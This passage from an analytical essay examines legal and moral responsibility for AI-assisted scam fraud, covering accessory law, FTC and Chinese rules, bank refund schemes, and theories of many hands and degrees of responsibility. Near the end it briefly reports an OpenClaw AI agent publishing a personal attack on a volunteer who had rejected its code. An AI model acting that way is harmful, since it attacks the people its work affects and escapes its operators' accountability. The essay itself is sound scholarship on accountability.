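*Cox* is a copyright case and does not govern fraud, but if judges applied its test to scams, even KT and 007TG might escape liability. Their tools have lawful uses and their advertising was aimed at exporters, so a prosecutor would need evidence that they had promoted fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning went too far. On her reading of the common law, a court can infer intent when someone acts knowing that a wrong is practically certain to follow, as when a person hands a gun to someone they know will shoot. She sided with Cox because it knew which connection a pirate had used but not who the pirate was.

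The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses a less demanding rule. Under the FTC Act, a company that gives others the means to deceive consumers can break the law. In 2024 the agency applied this rule to Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce product reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews. After a change of administration, the agency cancelled the ban in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports. Its chairman had dissented from the original order.

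The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* leaves the rule itself standing. A supplier can be liable for providing deceptive marketing material, for selling an inherently deceptive product, or for supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, will deceive consumers. The complaint against Rytr failed because nobody had alleged that the company knew or should have known that users were publishing false reviews. "Reason to know" is a much lower bar than intent, and a vendor in KT's position might well not clear it.

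Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law, in effect since 2015, makes it a crime to knowingly provide technical support, advertising or payment services to people committing crimes over information networks, if the circumstances are serious. Helping three or more clients can meet that threshold, and the maximum sentence is three years. A 2019 interpretation by the country's highest court and prosecution office lets judges infer knowledge from signs such as abnormal payment methods, false identities, or tools that help others evade supervision, unless other evidence contradicts the inference. Several of these signs match what C4ADS found. The notice on the seized Haiwang site cited different offences, including fraud. China has since proposed a broader law aimed at those who supply infrastructure for cybercrime.

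| Rule | Conduct required of the supplier | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| US federal aiding and abetting | An active step that helps the crime | Intent that the crime succeed |
| US contributory copyright infringement | Encouraging infringement, or selling a service with no substantial lawful use | Intent that customers infringe, which only this conduct can prove |
| US FTC Act, for a product with lawful uses | Supplying someone who deceives consumers | Knowledge or reason to know |
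| China, article 287-2 | Technical, advertising or payment help in serious circumstances | Knowledge, which judges may infer from suspicious signs |
| England, Fraud Act 2006, section 7 | Making or supplying an article, including software, for fraud | Knowledge that its design or adaptation is for fraud, or intent that someone use it for fraud |

The English offence is the closest fit for a tool vendor, because a prosecutor need not connect the software with any one stolen sum.

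### The neutral-tool defence

Suppliers have a good case against a rule that would hold them responsible just for knowing that some customers commit fraud. Almost every useful tool has criminal users, and the FTC's order repeats its chairman's objection that the case against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper and printers. The decision to defraud someone is made by another adult, or in a scam compound by the manager who coerces the worker, and a company that sells to the public on equal terms takes no part in it. Suppliers also forbid fraud and close accounts used for it, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted it to succeed.

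Liability for general knowledge would also fall on the wrong people. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them are scammers. If that certainty made it an accomplice, it could protect itself only by withdrawing the product or refusing whole groups of customers, perhaps everyone in Cambodia or everyone who writes in Burmese. Honest traders among them would lose a cheap translator, while the syndicates could afford to go elsewhere. China's experience suggests that offences based on knowledge also tend to catch minor figures. In some recent years, its prosecutors have charged more than 100,000 people under article 287-2, many for lending out bank cards or SIM cards.

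Critics answer that the present American rules give suppliers no reason to care about the harm their tools do. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the gun case, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), argues that companies do not reduce harms to outsiders when the activity causing those harms is profitable, and that tort law exists to change this by making companies pay. But that is an argument for charging suppliers the cost of the harm, which a legislature could do without calling them accomplices. A ban on fraud in a supplier's terms of service counts for less in its favour than it seems to, since such a ban is easy to write and Cox had a similar one.

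### Wilful blindness

The defence depends on suppliers not knowing about particular frauds, and some may have deliberately avoided finding out. Criminal courts have long treated people who do this as if they knew. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in a 2011 dispute over a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French competitor's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The justices held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, but not if it is merely careless or reckless.

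This answers much of the neutral-tool defence without threatening honest companies. A supplier can avoid wilful blindness without watching every customer, as long as it does not ignore strong suspicions about any of them. A vendor that sells ban-evasion tools to anonymous buyers and deliberately never asks what they do cannot use its ignorance as a defence. KT hid its own identity, which is a different kind of evidence because it suggests that the operators knew enough to fear being found.

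No public evidence shows OpenAI or Google avoiding the truth in this way. It would be different if a provider's staff flagged a reseller as a probable front for scammers and a manager told them to leave the account alone because it paid well. Even then, an American court might not find the provider to be an accomplice, because wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, and aiding and abetting also requires intent. Such conduct would matter more to the FTC, and it would matter morally on Lepora and Goodin's account if that account also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

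The doctrine also doesn't cover a company that never looks for misuse. Mexico accused the gun manufacturers of a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach" to their distributors, but the justices treated the missing controls as a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice. A provider that pays a team to search for scammers will keep forming specific suspicions that it must act on, while a competitor without such a team will form none. Sotomayor similarly objected that *Cox* leaves the company free to stop responding to piracy notices.

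## The view that platforms and carriers should pay because they can prevent the harm

Another view is that the law should put a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whether or not they knew of the wrongdoing. This avoids a problem with punishing only knowing help, which gives companies some reason not to find out. In online fraud, the loss would often fall on the social networks, messaging services, banks and internet providers between the syndicate and the target.

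Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed this argument about road crashes and other accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents, precautions and the legal system itself. Few people would ban cars to end road deaths, so the aim is to prevent the accidents that cost more than their prevention. The law can do this by charging the loss to the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, which he called the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the loss.

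Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of scam costs targets £100 million a year. Targets could prevent it by never answering strangers, but they would miss friendships and business worth £300 million to them. Banks could prevent it for £60 million by holding up suspicious payments, and a messaging platform could do so for £20 million by limiting new accounts. If targets bear the loss, the scams continue, because avoiding them would cost more. Banks or the platform would have reason to prevent the scams if they bore the loss, but the platform could do so for £40 million less. The syndicate could prevent the loss at no cost by ending the scams, but courts can rarely reach its money.

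Nobody knows the real costs of the harm or of preventing it. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed this problem in a 1972 paper on strict liability, which is liability without fault. Under their test, a court only has to decide which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court need not work out which precautions are worthwhile. A bank with records of millions of payments can make that comparison far better than someone who has received one deceptive message.

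This view does not require complicity. A bank that followed all its procedures and had no idea of the fraud may still owe the money, and paying it is no admission of guilt. A vendor that built its program for scammers is blameworthy even if withdrawing the program would have prevented nothing. Under the two views, different companies can therefore be responsible for the same fraud.

The argument also does not settle whether the man in the simplified case is responsible. He could have prevented the loss only by risking a beating, and he has no money, so he is not the cheapest avoider, but that bears only on who should cover the loss. If the woman's bank refunds her $40,000, a prosecutor can still charge him, and the arguments about duress, non-punishment and what he owes her are unchanged. The refund does remove one bad reason for pursuing him, which is that she can't recover the money from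 anyone else.

### How four regimes divide the loss

Several governments now apply similar reasoning. Their schemes differ mainly in whether a company must pay because of its position in the chain or only if it has broken a rule.

The UK comes closest to Calabresi and Hirschoff's test. Its rules cover authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending the money herself, as the woman in the simplified case did. They exclude international transfers and payments to crypto exchanges. Since October 2024 her own bank has had to refund her, normally within five business days. It can then recover half from the firm that received the money, but online platforms and telecoms companies pay nothing. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), written for the UK's payments regulator, the bank may keep back up to £100 and may refuse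 a customer who took too little care. Neither exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. Refunds are limited to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, makes firms pay for scam losses only if they failed in a duty. Allen & Gledhill (2024) explain that it assigns duties to banks, some other payment firms and mobile operators. These duties include sending real-time alerts and filtering scam messages, according to GASA's *Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework*. The framework assigns losses in an order that officials call a waterfall. The bank bears the full loss if it failed in a duty, the mobile operator bears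 it if only the operator failed, and the customer bears it if neither did. There is no fixed cap. But the framework covers only unauthorised transactions after phishing, in which a scammer obtains someone's login details and moves the money himself. It gives the woman in the simplified case nothing, and it leaves out online platforms, though a separate law lets Singapore's authorities order them to act against scams.

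On 28 May 2026 the Australian government placed parts of the banking, telecoms and digital platform sectors under its Scams Prevention Framework (Baker McKenzie 2026). Most duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams start on 31 March 2027. A firm that breaches them risks a penalty of up to A$50 million per contravention and claims for damages from the people who lost money (Gilbert + Tobin 2026). Under a proposal still open for consultation in May, people with verified losses below A$3,000 would get automatic refunds without a full investigation. For larger losses, a single complaints body will hear cases against banks, telecoms companies and platforms together. The draft rules of November 2025 left out dating apps and online marketplaces, according to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*. The omission of dating apps is odd because the scheme has to deal with romance scams.

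The EU has agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will apply after a transition period. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment firm must refund a customer in full if a scammer poses as one of its employees and the customer reports the fraud to the firm and the police. For other scams, Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) reports that the firm is liable if it lacked adequate fraud prevention. A platform that knew of fraudulent content and did not remove it must compensate payment firms that have refunded their customers. The target therefore deals only with her bank, which has the lawyers and data to seek compensation from the platform.

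That right to recover fits another of Calabresi's ideas. He thought that when nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, the law should put the loss on the party that can most easily bargain with the others to correct a mistake in where the loss falls. Banks and platforms can negotiate over who should do what, which millions of targets cannot do.

### A loss of 10,000 under two of them

Suppose a woman loses 10,000 in local currency to scammers. In the first three cases, she sends it by bank transfer to a domestic account they control.

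| Case | She bears | Her bank bears | Another company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, bank applies the £100 deduction | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 (receiving firm) |
| UK, bank waives the deduction | £0 | £5,050 | £4,950 (receiving firm) |
| UK, vulnerable customer | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 (receiving firm) |
| UK, she pays through her own account at a crypto exchange | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Singapore, phishing, bank broke a duty | S$0 | S$10,000 | S$0 |
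| Singapore, phishing, only the mobile operator broke a duty | S$0 | S$0 | S$10,000 (mobile operator) |
| Singapore, phishing, nobody broke a duty | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| Singapore, she sends the money herself | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |

The second row is uneven because a receiving firm may take £50 off its half when the bank chooses not to apply the deduction, as the Payment Systems Regulator explains. A bank can also refund more than the rules require, so the zeros are minimums.

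The two rows where she is deceived into paying and loses everything are the closest to what compounds do. The UK rule is generous to someone who pays a fake landlord by bank transfer, but victims of fake crypto investments usually send their money through an exchange first.

### Voluntary cooperation in the United States

American law puts little of this loss on companies. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects bank customers against unauthorised transfers, but a target who sends the money herself has authorised the transfer. A federal Scam Center Strike Force seeks partnerships with technology companies, and officials ask the companies to help cut off the scammers, but the Associated Press describes this cooperation as voluntary.

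Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects platforms by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that somebody else provided. Kenneth Zeran sued America Online after an anonymous user posted hoax advertisements there with Zeran's phone number, offering T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. He argued that the company was liable because it was slow to act after he reported them. In 1997 a federal appeal court ruled against him. The judges feared that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Under the EU's new rule, by contrast, a platform's liability begins when it is notified.

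The statute also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so an American platform faces little legal risk whether it closes a suspected scammer's account or leaves it open.

Section 230's protection does not cover a company's own statements or federal crimes. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeal court let buyers cheated through Facebook advertisements sue Meta for allegedly breaking its promise to act against such advertisements, but held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim. This is a problem for the prevention argument, because people usually bring a negligence claim to argue that a company could have prevented a loss at reasonable cost. The claim that survived depends on a promise that a company can drop from its terms. Congress could still create a duty by statute, since it can amend Section 230.

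### What refunds changed in the UK

Most of the evidence on whether making companies pay changes what they do comes from the UK, where refunds have increased. In the first 18 months of the UK's refund scheme, to March 2026, customers got back 88 per cent of the money in qualifying claims, or £316 million (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Frontier Economics, which also counted claims that fell outside the rules, found that the share refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses, though inconsistent record-keeping explains part of that range.

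Frontier Economics also found that, in the first year of the scheme, the value of APP scams sent through the UK's main instant payment system was about 21 per cent below its 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, but the pattern across firms suggests that the rule helped reduce fraud. Firms that receive stolen money had generally paid nothing before October 2024. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52 to 94 per cent, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23 per cent. Part of that difference would probably have appeared without the rule, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

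UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reported instead that APP losses rose 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. Much of the disagreement is about dates. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money left the account, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes many older scams. UK Finance also includes business and international payments. The difference in dates explains less of the rise in 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses were up 22 per cent and cases up 25 per cent in the first half of the year. About 69 per cent of those cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, and buyers tend to notice that fairly soon. Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, so the early improvement may since have faded.

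There is no good estimate for the frauds that compounds specialise in. Frontier Economics' main figure counts only scams reported within six months, but one refund-claims firm found that its clients took up to 18 months on average to report investment scams. UK Finance says that people caught in romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed.

Some fraud has also moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams were stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the regulator had settled the rules. Which? (2026) notes a sharp rise in transfers within the same bank, which the scheme doesn't cover either.

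Frontier Economics compared the £73 million fall in fraud with £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for payment firms, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. It then added £18 million for scams that people had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million rise in international scams, which gave a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the scheme is worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it and the calculation leaves out the distress that people avoided. That seems fair, but the margin is thin, and it is likely to be thinner for compound scams, whose managers already prefer crypto.

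Banks think the law makes the wrong company pay. In 2025, 66 per cent of APP cases began online and 17 per cent through phone calls or texts, according to UK Finance, which wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute money and so has an obvious interest in the argument. Where a scam starts also doesn't show who could most easily have stopped it, and the online cases accounted for only 32 per cent of losses. Still, a bank sees the woman in the simplified case only when she pays, by which time she has trusted her correspondent for weeks and may ignore the bank's warnings. The platform could have noticed the account on its first day. Banks and platforms can probably prevent different scams, which is a reason to charge both.

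### What carriers can do without reading messages

Internet providers object that they cannot stop scam messages they cannot see, and that their customers want private connections. This is consistent with Calabresi's argument, because lost privacy counts as a downside of prevention. If a carrier could find one scam message only by reading everybody's, it would be one of the worst-placed parties in the chain to prevent the harm, and someone else should bear the loss.

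Companies can do much to prevent fraud without reading messages. A bank needs only the payment details, a messaging service can count how many strangers a new account writes to, and a satellite provider knows roughly where its dishes are. Starlink says it cut off 2,500 kits near scam compounds in 2025, although the Associated Press found its service in use at 13 newer sites. Starlink is also Myanmar's largest internet provider, so withdrawing from the country would disconnect many people who have nothing to do with fraud. A company that only passes data between other networks knows much less, so the argument supports little more than requiring it to act on credible reports.

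Other measures reduce privacy without anyone reading messages. Australia's November 2025 draft would have required firms to identify and verify new users. That would hinder a scammer with 50 profiles, but if the records leaked, it would also expose dissidents and people hiding from violent partners. The Australian Treasury (2026) asked in its consultation whether the later drafts balance regulation and privacy properly.

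### Blocked customers and careless ones

A company that pays for every scam it misses, but loses little when it turns away an honest customer, will turn away too many. UK payment firms told Frontier Economics that they might stop serving riskier customers. So far the extra checks seem to fall mainly on risky payments, such as those to crypto exchanges or abroad, and use of the instant payment system has kept growing. But delays also harm honest customers, and Frontier Economics did not include that harm in its estimates. The regulator had earlier valued it at £6 million to £25 million a year, which would cancel most or all of the £8 million gain in the more favourable of the final estimates. Platforms could do more damage than banks by turning away honest customers, because someone who loses a messaging account can lose touch with customers and relatives at once. A right to a quick appeal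 would give companies a reason to consider those losses too.

The other worry is that people who expect a refund will take less care. In the UK, banks have rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer was careless, and 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Banks told Frontier Economics that this exception is hard to use, so the figures partly reflect how hard carelessness is to prove. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey for the regulator in which people who had received refunds felt more vigilant afterwards, though people may overstate how careful they are.

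A better explanation for the lack of any visible change is that few people know about the scheme. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of it, and people don't become less careful because of a refund they don't expect. They could become less careful as more of them learn of it, most plausibly with small purchases, where the buyer suspects a fake and risks the money anyway. Someone who believes she is investing with a man she loves isn't thinking about refunds. The regulator's survey also found that 85 per cent of defrauded people suffered long-term effects, which a refund does not undo.

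## The view that the whole chain is responsible

Refunds determine who bears the cost of a scam, but not who did wrong. Some people hold that everyone in the chain shares responsibility for the fraud because they all contribute to it. Few of them want to punish everyone. They argue that blaming only the operator, the vendor or the bank misdescribes how the harm happens and leaves in place the arrangement that will cause it again.

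### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) pointed out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's policies that it is hard to call any of them morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands, which is now its usual name, and he has since applied it to an oil spill, the financial crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

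Thompson rejects two common ways round the problem. The first is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. The second is to blame only the organisation, which makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. In a scam chain, blaming only the syndicate's boss would excuse a vendor that built its program for scammers. Blaming the chain as a unit would treat that vendor the same as the coerced worker its customers beat. People who say that the whole chain is responsible can easily make this second mistake.

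His alternative is to judge each person separately. Someone is responsible for an outcome if their conduct was one of its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that this works better in large organisations than people expect, provided we reject some familiar excuses. If "someone else would have done it" excused one contributor, it would excuse every contributor, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. An executive who did not foresee a particular subordinate's act cannot plead ignorance if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

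That standard is stricter on suppliers than American accomplice law. A model provider that knows scammers use its models for translation could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a particular syndicate. It would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions against scammers in general. Thompson is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice, since they usually mean that they disliked their options. A company that blames competition for its lax checks is making the same excuse, whereas the coerced operator is compelled in the ordinary sense.

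Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but investigators can ask who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no individual caused online fraud in Southeast Asia, but somebody decided to sell a tool that carries over a banned account's data.

### Computers and the loss of accountability

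In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to software, where separate teams and companies write the parts of a program. She described it as one of four barriers to holding people accountable. The other three are that developers describe bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer itself, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for the harm they cause. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, updates the four barriers for machine learning.

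Some of the barriers apply to the scam chain better than others. The problem of many hands applies well, since KT combines its vendor's code with other companies' models, each the work of hundreds of people. Blaming bugs applies poorly, because nothing malfunctions when a program turns a lie into good Turkish, though a similar claim is that some misuse is unavoidable if a product is to be useful. KT has gone further than disclaiming liability by concealing who its owners are.

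Cooper and colleagues also use the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an actor who must explain their conduct and a forum that can question them, judge the answer and perhaps impose a penalty. The baker in Turkey lacks such a forum. He can complain to his bank or the police, but he has never heard of KT and has no reason to think that OpenAI's model wrote to him. So nobody asks the suppliers to explain their conduct, whether or not they have good answers. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm back through the components of an AI system as a solvable technical problem. In this chain, investigators needed leaked files and access to the programs' code to trace the harm as far as they did.

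Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper problem. He starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Manufacturers pass control to users through a device's instructions, written or merely understood, which describe what it will do. This transfer fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the building's owner did not choose it, so neither can fairly be blamed. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up these machines, which he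 considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Most scam software falls outside his argument. Unlike the lift, which does harm by departing from what its owners want, KT does harm by giving its customers what they want. Nobody can predict a language model's exact wording, but a manager still knows that the conversation is meant to end in theft, just as an arsonist is guilty even if he could not foresee how the fire would spread. Software that chose its own targets and lies would be closer to the lift. Matthias no longer attributes the gap mainly to unpredictable machines. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich, "who can afford to ignore every rule".

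### Research on AI supply chains

Studies of the people who build AI systems suggest why often nobody feels answerable for those systems. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Engineers usually assemble a product from modules that other people made, then pass it on to others who adapt it. Widder and Nafus found that many considered the questions in ethics guidelines to be outside their power, abilities or job, and expected people earlier or later in the chain to deal with them. Modular work encourages this, because modules are designed so that people can use them without knowing how they work and make them without knowing what they are for. The freelancer who built part of SCRM Champion from a list of features may have felt the same. Such interviews are good evidence of what engineers feel responsible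 for, but engineers can be responsible for more than they feel responsible for.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, list "dispersed responsibility" among the harms that AI supply chains create. People made these chains and can redesign them, but Hopkins and colleagues note that the chains look as if they had grown by themselves, which encourages people to assume that nobody has much responsibility for them. They sort responses to harm into four kinds. For the woman in the simplified case, recourse would mean stopping the harm, for example by closing the account that writes to her. Repair would mean getting her money back from the syndicate, reparation would mean compensation from somebody else, and prevention would have kept the message from reaching her. A platform, the police, a bank and a model provider could each take on one of these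 without first agreeing on who is most to blame. Hopkins and colleagues developed their scheme on an example from health care, where the suppliers want the product to help people, whereas the deployer in the scam chain wants the harm and will work to defeat every one of these responses.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers, it identifies 20 conditions under which nobody can be made accountable for an AI system, however hard people try. Interviewees talked most about unclear law, then about responsibility getting lost between companies. One engineer imagined AI developers behaving like an aircraft maker that blames its suppliers by saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

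Nguyen and colleagues then applied their list to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents with little supervision, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. This case is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because somebody had set up the agent and could have stopped it. That person was to blame but had not yet been found. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes, for instance by requiring operators to register.

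Finding the people responsible requires knowing how the companies are connected. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations that develop, finance, sell or regulate AI. They argue that a map like this can show where regulators would have the most effect. It works best for organisations that want publicity, because the documents are mostly news stories, press releases and company blogs. Coverage is also densest around the 36 large developers where the search began. Such a map would probably miss the undisclosed link between 007TG and HiSeven, so a regulator using it would mostly see the part of the scam chain that is already easiest to see.

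### Calculating degrees of responsibility

If everyone in the chain shares responsibility, it is natural to ask how much each of them has. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A contributor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contributor. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If she wins by 11 votes to 0, five supporters would have to switch sides before any other supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

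Suppose that defrauding the woman requires one particular syndicate, one particular platform, at least one of 2 vendors, at least one of 20 AI models and at least one of 10 operators. Suppose also that each model has a different provider and that all of these parties are contributing at once. One provider's withdrawal would stop the fraud only if the other 19 had already withdrawn, so k is 19 for each provider. The other figures follow from the same reasoning.

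| Contributor | Number contributing | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each | Sum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndicate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Platform | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool vendor | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Model provider | 20 | 19 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Operator | 10 | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 5, so they are not shares of one total. Each group's degrees add up to 1 however many members it has, so adding members lowers each one's degree without reducing the harm. If another 20 providers start supplying the syndicate, each provider's degree falls from 1/20 to 1/40, but the woman still loses $40,000 and the fraud is harder to stop. If 19 of the original 20 withdraw, the last one's degree rises to 1, although it is doing the same thing as before.

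The result also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone contributes at once. In practice, one model probably wrote any given message, though the others could have. Chockler and Halpern count only changes to what actually happened, so leaving the other 19 models idle adds nothing to k, and the provider whose model wrote the message has a degree of responsibility of 1. A provider can therefore cite its many competitors as a reason for its small share only in frauds to which those competitors actually contributed.

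The formula does not account for threats or knowledge. An operator whose managers beat him has twice the degree of responsibility of a model provider, which is under no threat. The platform has the same degree as the syndicate, even though it cannot read the messages and would prefer that the fraud did not happen. A vendor that designed its program for scammers has the same degree as one that scammers deceived.

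Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the average of a person's degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thinks possible, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Their example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose a model provider thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular request comes from this syndicate. Its degree of blame for the fraud is then 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. A provider could lower that figure by not looking for scammers, unless the calculation uses what it ought to have believed. This measure does not account for threats either.

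The measure does capture part of how people judge responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, used it to explain how people assign responsibility when several contributors produce a result together, but found that they also had to include how important each contributor looked beforehand. On that basis, most people would hold the syndicate much more responsible than the platform.

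Some philosophers reject the idea of dividing responsibility into shares. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* sets out the argument that when people knowingly act together, each is fully responsible for what they do, just as everyone who throws a stone at an execution is guilty of killing the victim. If a million people each did a millionth of a killing and each bore only a millionth of the guilt, no one would be guilty of murder. Like Kutz's principle, this covers the syndicate's managers and any vendor that joined in their plans, but not a provider that doesn't know it is taking part. Calculating degrees of responsibility is more useful for prevention than for blame, because a degree of 1 marks a point where one refusal would stop the fraud. In practice a syndicate can move to another platform, so such points are rarer than the example suggests.

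### Does a scam chain contain a gap?

According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors hold in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015) that the problem arises only when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual in it. By that test, the fraud against the woman involves no such problem, because the syndicate's leaders are plainly to blame, and the number of other contributors doesn't reduce their guilt.

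Other philosophers doubt that such gaps are common anywhere. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick" and arise mainly from the methods people use to look for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm done with AI usually involves too many responsible people, not too few. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a kind of harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they took every reasonable care.

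On this view, a model provider that learned its software had written the messages would owe the woman an account of what it had done to prevent this. That would give her part of the explanation she now has nobody to ask for. But Kiener's main examples are accidents, whereas here a criminal's decision comes between the provider's conduct and the loss. A provider could reply that it helped make the harm possible but did not cause it. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive.

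Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five senses of responsibility: blame, liability, the duty to act, having to account for a harm, and having the character to take duties on. A chain can have a gap in one sense but not in the others. The scam chain has no gap in blame or liability. Courts can rarely reach the syndicate's money, but that is a failure of enforcement, and the law has long dealt with defendants who are out of reach. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that maritime courts can seize and sell a ship when its owner is too far away to sue. Investigators do much the same when they freeze a syndicate's cryptocurrency.

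The more serious gap is in the duty to prevent the fraud. Everyone must refrain from fraud, but no particular supplier had a duty to detect the operation before the woman received her first message. Each company could have seen part of it, but none had to work out that a new account, a reseller's traffic and a cluster of satellite dishes belonged together.

Saying that the chain as a whole has this duty may not help. The syndicate is an organised group, but the chain is a collection of parties with different aims that mostly do not know one another. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that calling such a random collection responsible adds nothing to saying that each of its members is. If so, anyone who holds the whole chain responsible has to show what each party failed to do. But Van de Poel and his co-authors argue that people with no common aim can sometimes be expected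 to organise themselves to avoid a harm. That is reasonable to expect of the large companies here, as WhatsApp has already passed OpenAI a lead that exposed a Cambodian operation, but not of operators whose managers watch them all day.

The whole-chain view is strongest when applied to the whole industry rather than a single fraud. Thompson found that even after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the damage from a large disaster may exceed what those people are responsible for. The leaders of one syndicate intended all of the woman's loss, but they did not create an industry with hundreds of thousands of workers, and other syndicates would continue without them.

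### Duties that do not depend on guilt

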